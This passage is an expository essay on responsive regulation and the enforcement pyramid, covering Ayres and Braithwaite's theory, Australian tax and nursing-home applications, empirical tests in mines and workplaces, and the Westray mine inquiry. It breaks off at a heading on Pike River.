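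Outsiders can undermine the agency's promise of leniency. Heyes warns that if citizens can sue polluters whom the agency has deliberately let off, firms in the lenient group are no longer treated leniently, and firms in the strict group have less reason to earn their way back. The agency may also fail to keep its promise to retaliate. Braithwaite noticed that Scholz's game implicitly gives the two players equal power, but a powerful firm may be able to reward an agency for going easy on it. In Scholz's pollution example, if the agency values political support for leniency more than preventing 25 tons of pollution, it will be flexible whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade every year.

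## Building the pyramid and moving up and down it

An agency that means to answer evasion with something harsher than a conversation needs a list of things it can actually do. For a single firm, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest six:

1. Persuasion.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction.
4. A criminal penalty, after a prosecution.
5. Suspension of the firm's licence, or a temporary shutdown of the plant.
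6. Permanent revocation of the licence.

They offered this list as an illustration, which they thought might suit nursing homes, workplaces or polluters, but not banks. They cared more about the pyramid's form than about any particular set of levels.

### Filling in the middle rungs

Suppose a regulator has two sanctions and faces five kinds of violation, which Ayres and Braithwaite label A to E in order of seriousness. The sanctions suit C and D but are too harsh for A and B, so the regulator will let those violations go. They are also too lenient for E, so a firm that commits it may profit even if it is punished. The regulator therefore needs at least three more sanctions, one each for A, B and E.

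Tying two nursing home residents to their chairs might be rated a B, and an inspector whose only sanction is to close the home won't evict sixty frail people over it. Similarly, many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers if imprisonment is mandatory. A designer can look for such gaps by listing the violations the agency expects and asking what penalty the courts and the public would accept for each.

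Ayres and Braithwaite add that a long list of sanctions gives the agency room to bluff, because a firm finds it hard to work out which one the agency could really impose. This seems to conflict with Scholz's view that firms must be able to recognise the agency's strategy, but the two are compatible if a firm is sure that evasion will bring a harsher response and unsure only how harsh.

### The benign big gun

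Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe an agency's top sanction, the more cases it will resolve through persuasion. Scholz agrees that the biggest credible threat determines the agency's bargaining power, even over firms that are already cooperating. If a firm expects to lose in the end, it has a reason to give in early.

But a severe top sanction doesn't by itself make a calculating firm comply at the first rung. Suppose a firm saves $50,000 for every quarter it leaves a hazard in place, and the agency fines it $20,000 after the first quarter, $40,000 after the second and $300,000 after the third. If fines stopped rising at $40,000, the firm would never comply, because it would still gain $10,000 a quarter. The threat of the $300,000 fine makes it comply, but only after two quarters, when it has gained $40,000. The agency can make the firm comply at once by also recovering the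 savings, because holding out for the first quarter would then cost the firm $20,000. Firms can also gain by drawing out negotiations, which postpones the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite would counter this with more frequent inspections as well as rising penalties.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that, because some people comply without calculating, an agency should have severe powers that everyone knows about, but its officers should seldom mention them. For example, an employee whose boss gives him $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague knows that she could punish him for pocketing the money, yet he feels trusted. If she tells him she will fire him unless he spends all of it on flowers, he no longer feels trusted. Similarly, a passing thought of trouble with the tax office may be enough to put cheating out of an honest taxpayer's mind, without his working out the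 odds. Ayres and Braithwaite cite psychological experiments in which conspicuous rewards and punishments made children and students less likely to adopt the desired behaviour as their own. Companies make decisions in very different settings, so the experiments make the argument plausible for firms but don't establish it.

Firms' beliefs about an agency may matter more than its actual powers. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors, found that the courts imposed trivial fines on polluters. Rather than the fines, the inspectors stressed the humiliation of appearing in court, and they behaved as if any firm that failed to comply would certainly be prosecuted. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in the United States, where firms go to court more readily. Even an agency with real power can come to look weak. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian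 Broadcasting Tribunal complained that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger", and newspapers repeated the phrase in their headlines, although the Tribunal could still take a station off the air. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore thought an agency might benefit for years from one famous case in which it used its full powers against a large company and won.

*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later set limits on the big-gun claim where the top sanction is violence.

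### The deterrence trap

Sometimes a fine large enough to deter a firm would also bankrupt it, a problem known as the deterrence trap. Suppose a firm worth $8 million can gain $1 million from a violation, with a 5 percent chance of being caught. Deterrence requires a fine of more than $20 million. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so the expected penalty is at most $400,000, however large the statutory fine. The trap is worst where violations are profitable and hard to detect, and where firms have few assets.

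Better detection helps, because the threat of losing $8 million is enough to deter the firm once the chance of being caught is above 12.5 percent. But carrying out the threat would close the firm and put its employees out of work, so a court may refuse. The agency can also use sanctions that don't come out of the firm's assets. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an agency working with a cooperative parent company to prosecute the manager of one defiant plant. They also recommend publicity, because executives whom Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed after corporate scandals cared a great deal about their reputations even when profits hadn't suffered.

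When an offence is too lucrative to deter, Ayres and Braithwaite would switch to incapacitation, which means taking away the firm's ability to offend. For example, the agency might suspend a licence or move residents out of a nursing home. Incapacitation also works on people who don't respond to incentives. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented government orders so much that they let the agency close them down rather than obey. Revoking a licence does much of the same damage to employees and customers as bankruptcy, but it ends the violation. Suspending the licence also ends the violation, and the firm can still get its licence back.

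### When to move, and when to skip a rung

An agency usually escalates because the firm has failed to respond, not because the original violation was serious. Ayres and Braithwaite want the agency to give plenty of warning before each step and enough time to comply. A warning letter should therefore state the fault, the required repair, the deadline and what the agency will do if the firm misses it. If the firm misses the deadline because its managers don't know how to fix the problem, Ayres and Braithwaite would have the agency persuade it to hire a consultant. Otherwise the agency moves up the pyramid, but only as far as it must to get compliance.

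Their account of Australian nursing home inspections suggests what should count as a reason to move down again. The inspection team negotiates a draft report with the home, then agrees a list of actions, and visits over the next month or two to check that the home has carried them out. The episode then ends, and the team stays away for a year or two. A completed repair is better evidence than a promise, and a repair that has lasted until a later visit is better still. Remorse is weaker evidence, because a calculating director can express it without giving anything up. A firm that makes a sacrifice to put things right is more convincing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct and on which senior managers should go.

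The agency should keep its records after forgiving a firm. The political theorist Robert Goodin recommended that politicians forgive each other between episodes but never forget what they learned, and Ayres and Braithwaite adapted his idea to regulation. A nursing home that stopped tying up its residents last year should get a polite first visit this year, but if the inspector finds residents tied up again, he might reasonably set a shorter deadline.

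An agency should start above the bottom rung when the harm could be grave, as with the unguarded press. Scholz wanted officials deciding which hazards deserve public monitoring to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether money could compensate for it. He contrasted financial losses with death and permanent environmental damage. An agency could use the same test to decide which violations should start on a higher rung, and could publish the list in advance so that firms don't have to guess. A late report would lead first to a phone call, while a disabled gas alarm in a mine would lead immediately to an order to stop work and clear the mine.

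Starting high may also make sense when the agency will not deal with the offender again. A foreign traveller who smuggles goods through customs once has no future relationship with the agency to protect. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that persuasion would fail with a purely calculating offender of this kind, but that the state could afford automatic punishment only for the most serious offences.

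Officials sometimes reverse the sequence. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* describes research by Jungmin Zhu and Marian Chertow on the Chinese province of Jiangsu, where local regulators at first enforced new energy-efficiency rules formally and coercively. They became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply and how those firms planned to do it. The strict start made clear to firms that the rules were in force, which a gentle start might not have done, but the case does not show that a gentle start would have worked less well.

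### A second pyramid, for the whole industry

Ayres and Braithwaite also propose a pyramid of strategies that a government can apply to an entire industry. At the base, the industry regulates itself. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state enforces them. The third is command regulation, in which the state writes the rules and officials decide whether to punish each violation. At the top, officials must punish every violation. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this last step to an army burning the bridges behind it, because an enemy that knows the army can't retreat will expect it to fight.

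Each step up makes regulation more rigid and more hostile, so both sides have a reason to make the lower levels work. Industry associations also have a reason to discipline members whose misconduct could bring stricter rules on everyone. Australian supermarkets, for example, negotiated a code for computerised checkouts with the Trade Practices Commission and consumer groups after legislators in one parliament introduced a bill that would have required a price label on every item. Under the code, if the checkout charged the wrong price, the customer got the item free, so customers enforced the code themselves, without an inspector.

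Enforced self-regulation goes further because it deals with firms one at a time. A company drafts rules for its own hazards, and the agency approves them or sends them back. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. The company also sets up its own inspection group, which the agency audits. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face prosecution. That duty is meant to address the main weakness of voluntary self-regulation. A company may be better able than the government to find its own violations but may not want to correct them.

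Company inspectors can be thorough. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming. A quality manager at a drug company told Braithwaite that he slipped weak samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them. A government inspector had no legal power to do this. If such methods catch more violations, they also help with the deterrence trap.

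Tailored rules could also settle disputes that general rules can't. Australian health officials wanted meatworks to wash their floors often, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because workers were carrying knives. Under enforced self-regulation, each meatworks could propose its own floor surface and washing schedule. But the agency has to judge every company's rulebook, which takes expertise its inspectors may lack, and workers in similar factories may get different protection. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that small firms would still need ordinary government inspection. They also suggest applying standard rules to any firm that doesn't ask for its own.

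Regulatory Frontlines treats the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy as a typical example. The agency may greatly reduce civil penalties and refrain from criminal prosecution for a firm that finds, reports and corrects its own violation and prevents a recurrence. The policy covers only part of the original idea, because the agency still writes the rules. But it does make moving down the pyramid predictable, since the firm knows in advance how to earn leniency.

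### Giving outsiders a seat

An inspector who deals with the same few firms for years is well placed both to build cooperation and to take bribes. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that the more cooperative Australian agencies tended to regulate a small number of companies in a single industry, with the same inspectors in regular contact. Agencies that fear corruption rotate their inspectors instead, but rotation frequent enough to prevent corruption may also prevent cooperation.

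Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a third party to enforcement. The group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute the firm if the regulator won't. In a unionised factory, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, question him at the closing meeting and receive a copy of his report. Most Australian states had recently adopted versions of this when the book came out.

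Firms could try to capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the seat, and rival candidates compete to represent each group, so that anyone who grew too friendly with the industry would risk losing the position. This works only where rivals exist. They found it hard to name a suitable group for corporate tax, and accepted that some groups would be too weak to matter and others too zealous to compromise. The right to sue also raises Heyes's concern again that citizens' lawsuits can undo an agency's promise of leniency. Access to information and a seat at the table don't create that problem, so an agency could try them first.

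### The pyramid of supports

A pyramid of sanctions gives a firm no reason to do better than the rules require. Braithwaite and his colleagues later added a pyramid of supports, in which the agency looks for what a firm does well and helps it do more of it. The levels might range from informal praise through grants to a public prize. A nursing home that has stopped using restraints, for example, might get money to train staff from other homes. The best firms are meant to show that a higher standard is possible, so that regulators can then bring the others up to it. Since the two pyramids are separate, an agency can praise a home for its care of dementia patients while fining it for inadequate fire exits.

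### The Australian Taxation Office's compliance model

By the late 1990s, many Australians thought it acceptable not to pay tax on cash income and doubted that the tax office could catch those who did this. The government was also planning a national goods and services tax, which would need the public's cooperation. According to Regulatory Frontlines, the office appointed Valerie Braithwaite in 1997 to help revise its enforcement strategy, so her account of the resulting Compliance Model is partly an insider's. The model matches the office's actions to styles of regulation and to taxpayers' motivational postures.

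| Level | What the office does | Style of regulation | Taxpayer's posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Educates, shares information, discusses | Self-regulation | Accommodation |
| Middle | Makes enquiries on the spot, then limited audits, then full audits | Increasingly strict | Capture, then resistance |
| Top | Prosecutes, seeks imprisonment | Command and control | Disengagement |

Accommodation and capture here correspond roughly to commitment and capitulation among the five postures. "Capture" has nothing to do with regulatory capture.

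Matching the response to the taxpayer's posture is the most doubtful part of the model. Auditing a resister who already pays his tax would only give him another grievance. If officers choose a response from posture alone, they are again sorting people into types, when the pyramid was supposed to let them respond to conduct. The model is safer as a set of questions for officers to ask than as a table for looking up responses.

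Staff had trouble applying the pyramid. Valerie Braithwaite reports that Vivienne Waller studied "walk-ins", visits in which tax officers checked small businesses' registration details and tried to establish a good working relationship. The officers weren't sure whether to note suspicious behaviour or check only registrations. The used-car dealers they visited didn't believe the stated purpose, because the government already had the details. Some visits led to enforcement, and Waller questioned the integrity of telling people one thing and doing another. A friendly visit at the base of the pyramid can therefore damage trust if the same officer is gathering evidence for the next level. The tax office could have avoided some of these problems by telling the dealers at the start what its officers would do if they saw something wrong.

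Jenny Job, Andrew Stout and Rachael Smith, who helped to introduce responsive regulation in Australia, New Zealand and Timor Leste, described pressure to reinterpret its core ideas to suit established habits. Valerie Braithwaite thought the hardest change for a large bureaucracy was adjusting punishment to a taxpayer's efforts to put things right. Officials used to applying the same penalty to the same error must now defend giving different penalties to two taxpayers who made it. Braithwaite accepted that fixed procedures work well for processing ordinary returns in bulk, but thought judgement was most needed for unclear law, complaints and serious non-compliance.

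That judgement needs legal limits. Freedman (2011), in *Responsive Regulation, Risk, and Rules*, argues that even if tax authorities build trust and consult interest groups, responsive regulation will fail without legal structures and administrative safeguards, because taxpayers won't see the system as fair. At a minimum, an officer who treats one taxpayer more leniently than another should probably have to record why, and the other should be able to appeal.

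Tax authorities in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia and Pennsylvania adapted the Australian model, and many other regulators drew up their own pyramids. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Braithwaite (2015) collected examples ranging from the Dutch food safety authority to a patient safety commission in Oregon. They worked from the agencies' websites and public documents and did not evaluate the results. They found it difficult to tell whether an agency had applied the principles or only endorsed them.

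## What tests found in nursing homes, mines and workplaces

An agency can endorse responsive regulation without practising it, which makes it hard to find out whether the theory works. Most researchers have tested one part of it at a time, such as whether managers comply because they fear sanctions, or whether a fine has any effect beyond that of the inspector's visit. Very few have studied regulators who start with persuasion, escalate when it fails and forgive firms that then cooperate.

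### Fear and respect in Australian nursing homes

In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian federal government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes, covering matters from health care to privacy. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed directors for their study of deterrence just after the directors' first inspections under these standards. The homes were well suited to testing deterrence. They had about 40 employees on average, and 76 percent of the directors agreed that they had the final say on most decisions that mattered, so a threat that worried the director should have changed how the home was run. The inspectors' ratings were also unusually consistent. When nurses employed by the researchers joined inspection teams and rated the same homes independently, the reliability coefficients were between 0.93 and 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

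The interviewers asked each director to imagine that her home kept failing six standards. She estimated the probability *D* that the government would find out, the probability *P* that it would then impose each of five sanctions, and the severity *S* of each sanction, on a scale where losing funding for new admissions counted as 1. Her expected penalty for breaking the rules was the sum of *D* × *P* × *S* over the five sanctions. On average, directors put the chance of federal detection at 76 percent and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42 percent. The median director rated that loss as five times as bad as losing funding for new admissions. With these figures, losing all funding adds 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6, to the expected penalty.

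These totals did not explain which homes complied. Deterrence was also no stronger for owners, for-profit homes or directors who said they often thought about sanctions. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) tested the model again on panel data, which follow the same homes over time. *Procedural Justice* (1996) cites both studies as evidence that expected costs do not generally explain compliance in these homes.

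This finding is a bigger problem for simple deterrence theory than for the enforcement pyramid. Every home in the study faced the same sanctions, and Braithwaite and Makkai thought, based on their fieldwork, that directors greatly overestimated the chance of punishment. The study therefore compared more worried directors with less worried ones, but had no comparison group of homes free of the threat. The threat of a severe sanction may have kept all the homes cooperative, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict, or it may have had no effect.

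Other analyses of these homes looked at how inspectors treated people. *Trust and Compliance* (1994), by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, reports that compliance improved where directors felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), by the same researchers, reports that homes did better after visits from inspectors who showed clear disapproval of wrongdoing but treated staff with respect than after visits from inspectors who stigmatised staff or who were tolerant and expressed little disapproval. If that is right, inspectors at the base of the pyramid should criticise violations plainly while remaining respectful to staff.

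*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) also reports that informal praise from inspectors helped to explain which homes had improved two years later. But the praise was not randomly assigned. A home whose staff have already decided to do better is pleasant to inspect and easy to praise, and statistical controls may not remove that difference. Braithwaite and colleagues say they could not run randomised trials of different regulatory treatments in nursing homes.

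### Ritualism

*Regulating Aged Care* also draws on two decades of fieldwork in the United States, England and Australia, including observation of all or much of 157 inspection visits. Its main finding was about ritualism, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. A ritualistic firm accepts the prescribed means of reaching a goal but loses sight of the goal.

In one filthy American home, for example, inspectors had earlier required the staff to write goals into each resident's care plan. The staff treated this as paperwork and wrote goals they could hardly miss. One resident was to keep food out of her purse on three days of the week, and another was to control his "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day. The inspectors privately thought the home should probably close, and they had a severe sanction available. But a lawyer for another home had recently given them such a rough time that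 they didn't want to go through it again, so they responded weakly.

Detailed rules seem to make ritualism worse. If inspectors count how many residents attend activities, managers will wheel in residents who are asleep. At the time of the research, the United States had 30 or 40 nursing home regulations for every one in Australia, and no American inspector could keep them all in mind. Braithwaite and colleagues watched inspectors decide from general impressions whether a home had done something wrong and then search for a regulation to cite, so the number of violations they recorded depended partly on how hard they searched.

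The vaguer Australian standards produced more consistent ratings. Under one of them, inspectors judge whether a home provides a homelike environment. Inspectors who talked to residents agreed well even on this subjective-sounding standard, with kappa scores between 0.77 and 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) In New York, evaluators counted it as a mistake when an inspector watched a resident's care and found that her pressure sore was getting worse, because the protocol required inspectors to read only the chart.

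Ritualism can therefore make compliance data misleading, as well as affecting residents. Braithwaite and colleagues judged that more than 90 percent of the American homes they observed between 1987 and 1991 would have failed the Australian standard on restraints. American inspectors mostly passed homes where half the residents were tied up or sedated. A researcher who compared official compliance rates could have concluded that these homes were doing well.

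The pyramid is also vulnerable to ritualism. An inspector who de-escalates when the documents are in order rewards firms for producing documents. Illinois once paid nursing homes more when their measured quality improved. The scheme won an award from Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, but Braithwaite and colleagues later called it a major policy disaster because homes can so easily meet such targets ritualistically. Any pyramid of supports that gives out grants or prizes runs the same risk.

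These conclusions rest on the judgement of researchers who were involved in what they studied. John Braithwaite had helped invent responsive regulation, and he and Valerie Braithwaite had advised the Australian government on nursing homes. They also sometimes changed what they were observing. After one American inspection, John Braithwaite asked why a high rate of medication errors hadn't counted as a serious failure. The inspectors realised that it should have and went to change their report, while the director of nursing wept. The incident suggests that a rating can depend heavily on who is present.

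### Coal mines

Braithwaite's study of coal mine disasters can't show that the pyramid works, because he chose cases in which miners had died. That is a sensible way to learn how law-breaking contributes to disasters. But to estimate how many deaths a style of enforcement prevents, a researcher would also need to study mines that broke the same rules without an explosion and mines that inspectors had persuaded to change.

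Later econometric work covers ordinary mines as well, but it mostly tests the amount of enforcement. Inspectors visit every American underground coal mine at least once a quarter, so a lack of visits cannot explain a weak result there. In *Data Mining Mining Data* (2004), Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth ran more than 200 versions of their analysis and chose the one most favourable to the federal mine safety agency. Even so, they concluded that miners would gain more if the government moved part of the enforcement budget to health measures such as screening for heart disease. Because every mine in their data had regular inspections, this is evidence about slightly more or less enforcement, not about what would happen without inspections.

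### Factories and building sites

The best-known numbers come from Gray and Scholz (1989), *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, which combined injury and inspection records for 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected about a quarter of these plants each year. The plants in the sample averaged 523 workers in 1979, compared with 87 for all manufacturing plants that OSHA covered, so the results may not apply to small firms.

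Simply comparing inspected plants with others is misleading because inspectors tend to visit dangerous plants, which will have more injuries even if the visits help. A plant that had an unusually bad year will also tend to improve afterwards, with or without a visit. Gray and Scholz therefore looked at percentage changes in each plant's injuries and modelled this improvement separately. They found that a plant reversed about half of an unexplained rise in injuries in the next year, and nearly all of it within three years.

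After allowing for this, they estimated that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would reduce injuries that led to time off work by 1.6 percent (rounded to 2 percent in the paper's abstract), and that a 10 percent higher average penalty would reduce them by about 0.9 percent. In these plants, 68 more inspections with penalties a year would prevent about 2,130 injuries, and adding about $70 to the average penalty would prevent about 1,230. The size of the penalty mattered, but less than the number of penalties. Much of the effect came one or two years later.

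A penalty averaging roughly $700 is unlikely to deter a firm with 500 workers. Scholz later suggested that inspections with penalties work by drawing busy managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked and would want to fix anyway. If so, many of the firms were more like Kagan and Scholz's incompetent organizations than their amoral calculators. But if inspections work only by drawing attention to hazards, it is unclear why they have to include a penalty.

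Scholz and Gray (1997), in *Can government facilitate cooperation?*, found that routine inspections in the same 6,842 plants reduced injuries only when the inspector imposed a penalty. Inspections that followed a complaint from workers reduced injuries with or without a penalty. Scholz and Gray think this is because managers learn from a complaint that their workers don't trust them on safety, which is worth knowing even if the inspector fines nobody. This gives some support to tripartism, since it suggests that workers can make a mild response effective.

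The result for routine visits seems to count against a pyramid that starts with advice. In their 2016 review, *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement*, Emile Tompa and colleagues similarly found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. However, an inspection may end without a penalty because the inspector found nothing wrong, which leaves the firm little to fix. In responsive regulation, the inspector finds a hazard, gives a warning and returns to check. To test this approach, researchers would have to separate warnings from clean inspections, and warnings that were followed up from those that weren't.

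California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allows a fair test of their effect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, relative to the comparison group. This is the most convincing evidence here that inspections cause improvement. But inspectors decided for themselves how to respond to violations, so the study can't separate the effects of warnings and fines.

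Two comparisons of American states come closer to testing styles of enforcement. Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, used state-level data on OSHA enforcement and found that cooperation increased enforcement's effect on injury rates. He describes the more effective strategy as punishing less often but more intensively, which is roughly the overall pattern a working pyramid should produce. He also found that the policy's intended beneficiaries opposed cooperation and sabotaged it. State averages can't show whether inspectors punished the firms that had refused to cooperate, though, because a state could produce the same pattern by heavily fining a few firms chosen at random.

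Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* compared construction safety in the 21 states that run their own enforcement with safety in states where federal inspectors enforce the rules. The rules differ little, but state inspectors typically cited fewer violations and collected lower fines for each one. Federal enforcement was associated with fewer nonfatal injuries but more deaths.

This combination is strange, because a safer building site should have fewer deaths and fewer nonfatal injuries. Morantz suggests that firms under federal enforcement may report fewer of their nonfatal injuries, whereas a death is hard to hide. If so, the milder states may have been safer. She thinks it equally possible that the two styles are good at preventing different kinds of accident. Underreporting would be a problem for Gray and Scholz too, because their injury counts also came from a survey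 of workplaces. If a penalty led a manager to record fewer injuries, the plant would look safer than it was.

Cooperation is also hard to achieve in construction. As Morantz notes, the site, the process and the workforce usually change with each project, so an inspector and a site manager may never meet again. Scholz's game theory would predict less cooperation there than in a factory that has operated at the same site for decades.

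### Few regulators follow the pyramid

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) tried to test the theory directly by asking firms how they and an agency had reacted to each other throughout an investigation. They distinguished the tit-for-tat version of the theory from one that draws on restorative justice, an approach in which the people affected by a wrong discuss how to repair it.

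They found little evidence that regulators used tit-for-tat. Where regulators did use it, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but none that it changed their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that the restorative version changed attitudes, but none that it changed behaviour.

Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that the pyramid is supposed to make compliance in firms' interest and also to make punishment seem more legitimate, because the agency tried milder methods first. If punishment did seem more legitimate, firms' attitudes should have shown it. But the failure to find an effect on attitudes is weak evidence that there isn't one, because there was so little tit-for-tat in the data.

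*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) helps explain why tit-for-tat is so rare. Mascini and Van Wijk observed inspectors, interviewed people and ran a survey. Inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles at work prevented them from using the style that fitted best. Firms also tended to see more coercion than inspectors intended, so a shopkeeper might place a visit in the middle of the pyramid when the inspector would place it at the base. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) adds that front-line officials need guidance documents or training to handle their extra discretion without risking inconsistency and favouritism.

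If inspectors seldom follow the pyramid, comparisons between agencies will understate how well it could work. Suppose that following it properly would raise the share of firms that comply by 20 percentage points, but an agency follows it in only one case in ten and handles the rest as before. Its overall compliance rate will then rise by only 2 points. Because the sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of the difference, a researcher would need about 100 times as many firms to detect a 2-point rise as a 20-point one. Without such a large sample, a study would probably find no effect even if the theory is true.

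This offers supporters only limited comfort. If trained, well-meaning inspectors can't follow the pyramid in ordinary conditions, that counts against it as a policy, whatever it might achieve in ideal conditions.

The largest body of evidence that Braithwaite cites comes from Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues' (2016) *What Works?*, a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. They conclude that a mixture of interventions, which they compare to responsive regulation, is likely to have the biggest impact. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) quotes their finding that single strategies have "minimal-to-no deterrent impact", and Braithwaite's website lists the review among the evidence that responsive regulation is effective.

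The review supports giving inspectors several tools, but it doesn't show that they should start with the mildest or let the firm's response decide when to use a harsher one. An agency that tossed a coin to decide whether to advise or fine each violator would also be using a mixture. Braithwaite's list also includes Ivec and Braithwaite's collection of agencies' pyramids, which they compiled without evaluating the results.

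### What an evaluator would have to measure

Black and Baldwin (2007) warn that the success or failure of regulation is often extremely hard to measure. Measurements of the pyramid would have to start with the inspectors. Braithwaite, writing about restorative justice, suggests that researchers put more effort into studying how well people choose strategies, and the same applies to research on the pyramid. An evaluator would need a dated record of what the inspector found, what he asked for and by when, what the firm did, and what the inspector did next.

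The evaluator could then compare how often the agency escalated against firms that missed the deadline and firms that met it. Suppose the agency took a harsher step against 10 of the 50 firms that missed it and 15 of the 150 that met it. Those rates are 20 and 10 percent, so cooperation made only a small difference to how the agency behaved. An agency that followed the pyramid closely would escalate against nearly all the firms that missed the deadline and almost none that met it, except where a firm had a good excuse or the danger justified starting higher. A raw count of escalations is much less informative, because a low count could mean that almost every firm cooperated or that the agency rarely escalated against those that didn't.

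Firms may misread the inspector, so the evaluator should also ask managers what they thought he was doing and what they expected to happen if they refused. If a manager mistook a friendly visit for the start of a prosecution, her case is little evidence of how persuasion works.

Compliance records are not enough as an outcome measure, because of ritualism. In *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses about the compliance systems that the competition regulator had encouraged, and sometimes forced, firms to adopt. Such a survey can show whether firms have set up the systems, but a system on paper may not change what anyone does. In a nursing home, an evaluator might send a second team, unannounced, to talk to residents. In a factory, she might check the employer's injury log against hospital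 records. She would also have to keep watching for several years, given how long the effects took to appear in Gray and Scholz's plants.

To find out whether opening with persuasion causes better results, an agency would have to stop letting inspectors choose which firms get it. For a list of moderate violations, it could randomly assign some district offices to begin with a warning and a deadline, and others to begin with a fine. Both groups would then escalate against firms that didn't fix the problem. A third group could give advice and never escalate, to test whether the threat behind the warning matters, although an agency might reasonably refuse to try that with dangerous violations. Assigning whole districts would be better than assigning single firms, because firms talk to each other and would soon learn that the rules differed.

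Even a good experiment of this kind would provide little evidence about the top of the pyramid. If 1,000 firms break a rule and one in ten ignores each step, 100 are fined, 10 are prosecuted and one loses its licence. A researcher can't estimate the effect of revoking licences from a single case, and the theory is mainly about the effect on the other 999 firms. A better test would use a place where the legislature gave an agency the power to revoke licences, or took it away, while the inspectors and their instructions stayed the same. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, more firms should settle at the first conversation soon after the agency gains the power, even if it never revokes a licence.

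## Disasters blamed on over-cooperative inspectors

Without experiments of that kind, people who distrust gentle enforcement tend to cite disasters as evidence. This evidence is unusually detailed because an official inquiry can obtain the inspectors' letters and notes and question the inspectors about each decision. Inquiries into two mine explosions, in Canada and New Zealand, found that inspectors had known of a serious hazard, told the company to deal with it, and done nothing harsher when it didn't. Critics blame responsive regulation for failures like these, but its defenders can say that the inspectors weren't practising it.

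### Westray

On 9 May 1992 an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed all 26 miners working there at the time. Richard (1997), in *Report of the Westray Mine Public Inquiry*, called the disaster predictable and therefore preventable. Sparks from a cutting machine had probably lit methane, and the burning gas then set off coal dust that had built up in the tunnels. The law required Westray either to clear the dust or to make it non-explosive by stonedusting. According to the Government of Nova Scotia, volunteers did the stonedusting sporadically, on overtime.

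On 29 April, ten days before the explosion, inspectors ordered the company to deal with the dust. The company ignored the two orders that required immediate action. An inspector, Albert McLean, returned to the mine on 6 May, but the Westray Mine Public Inquiry (1997) notes that he did not go back underground to check whether the company had complied.

The inspectors had little chance of seeing how the mine normally operated. According to the inquiry's findings, published by the Government of Nova Scotia, inspectors usually announced their visits, let managers accompany them and relied on managers to choose the route. Miners were reluctant to talk in front of their bosses. When one of them, Carl Guptill, complained about safety, officials investigated only part of his complaint, relied on the company's statements and told the company his name. Someone then removed references to the complaint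 from a meeting's minutes. Officials also changed a record of the extra time the company had been given to produce its stonedusting plan.

Jack Noonan, who ran the province's workplace safety division, justified this passivity with a doctrine called internal responsibility. It usually means that employers and workers have primary responsibility for safety in their workplace. Noonan took it to mean that inspectors should train and persuade, mostly when managers or workers approached them. The inquiry could not tell whether his officials had followed this doctrine before the explosion or adopted it afterwards as an excuse.

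The province also had an interest in keeping the mine open. It had agreed to buy 275,000 tonnes of Westray's coal a year, and Donald Cameron, the minister responsible for industry, had championed the project. But the inquiry found no evidence that his staff had ever told him the mine was unsafe.

### Pike River

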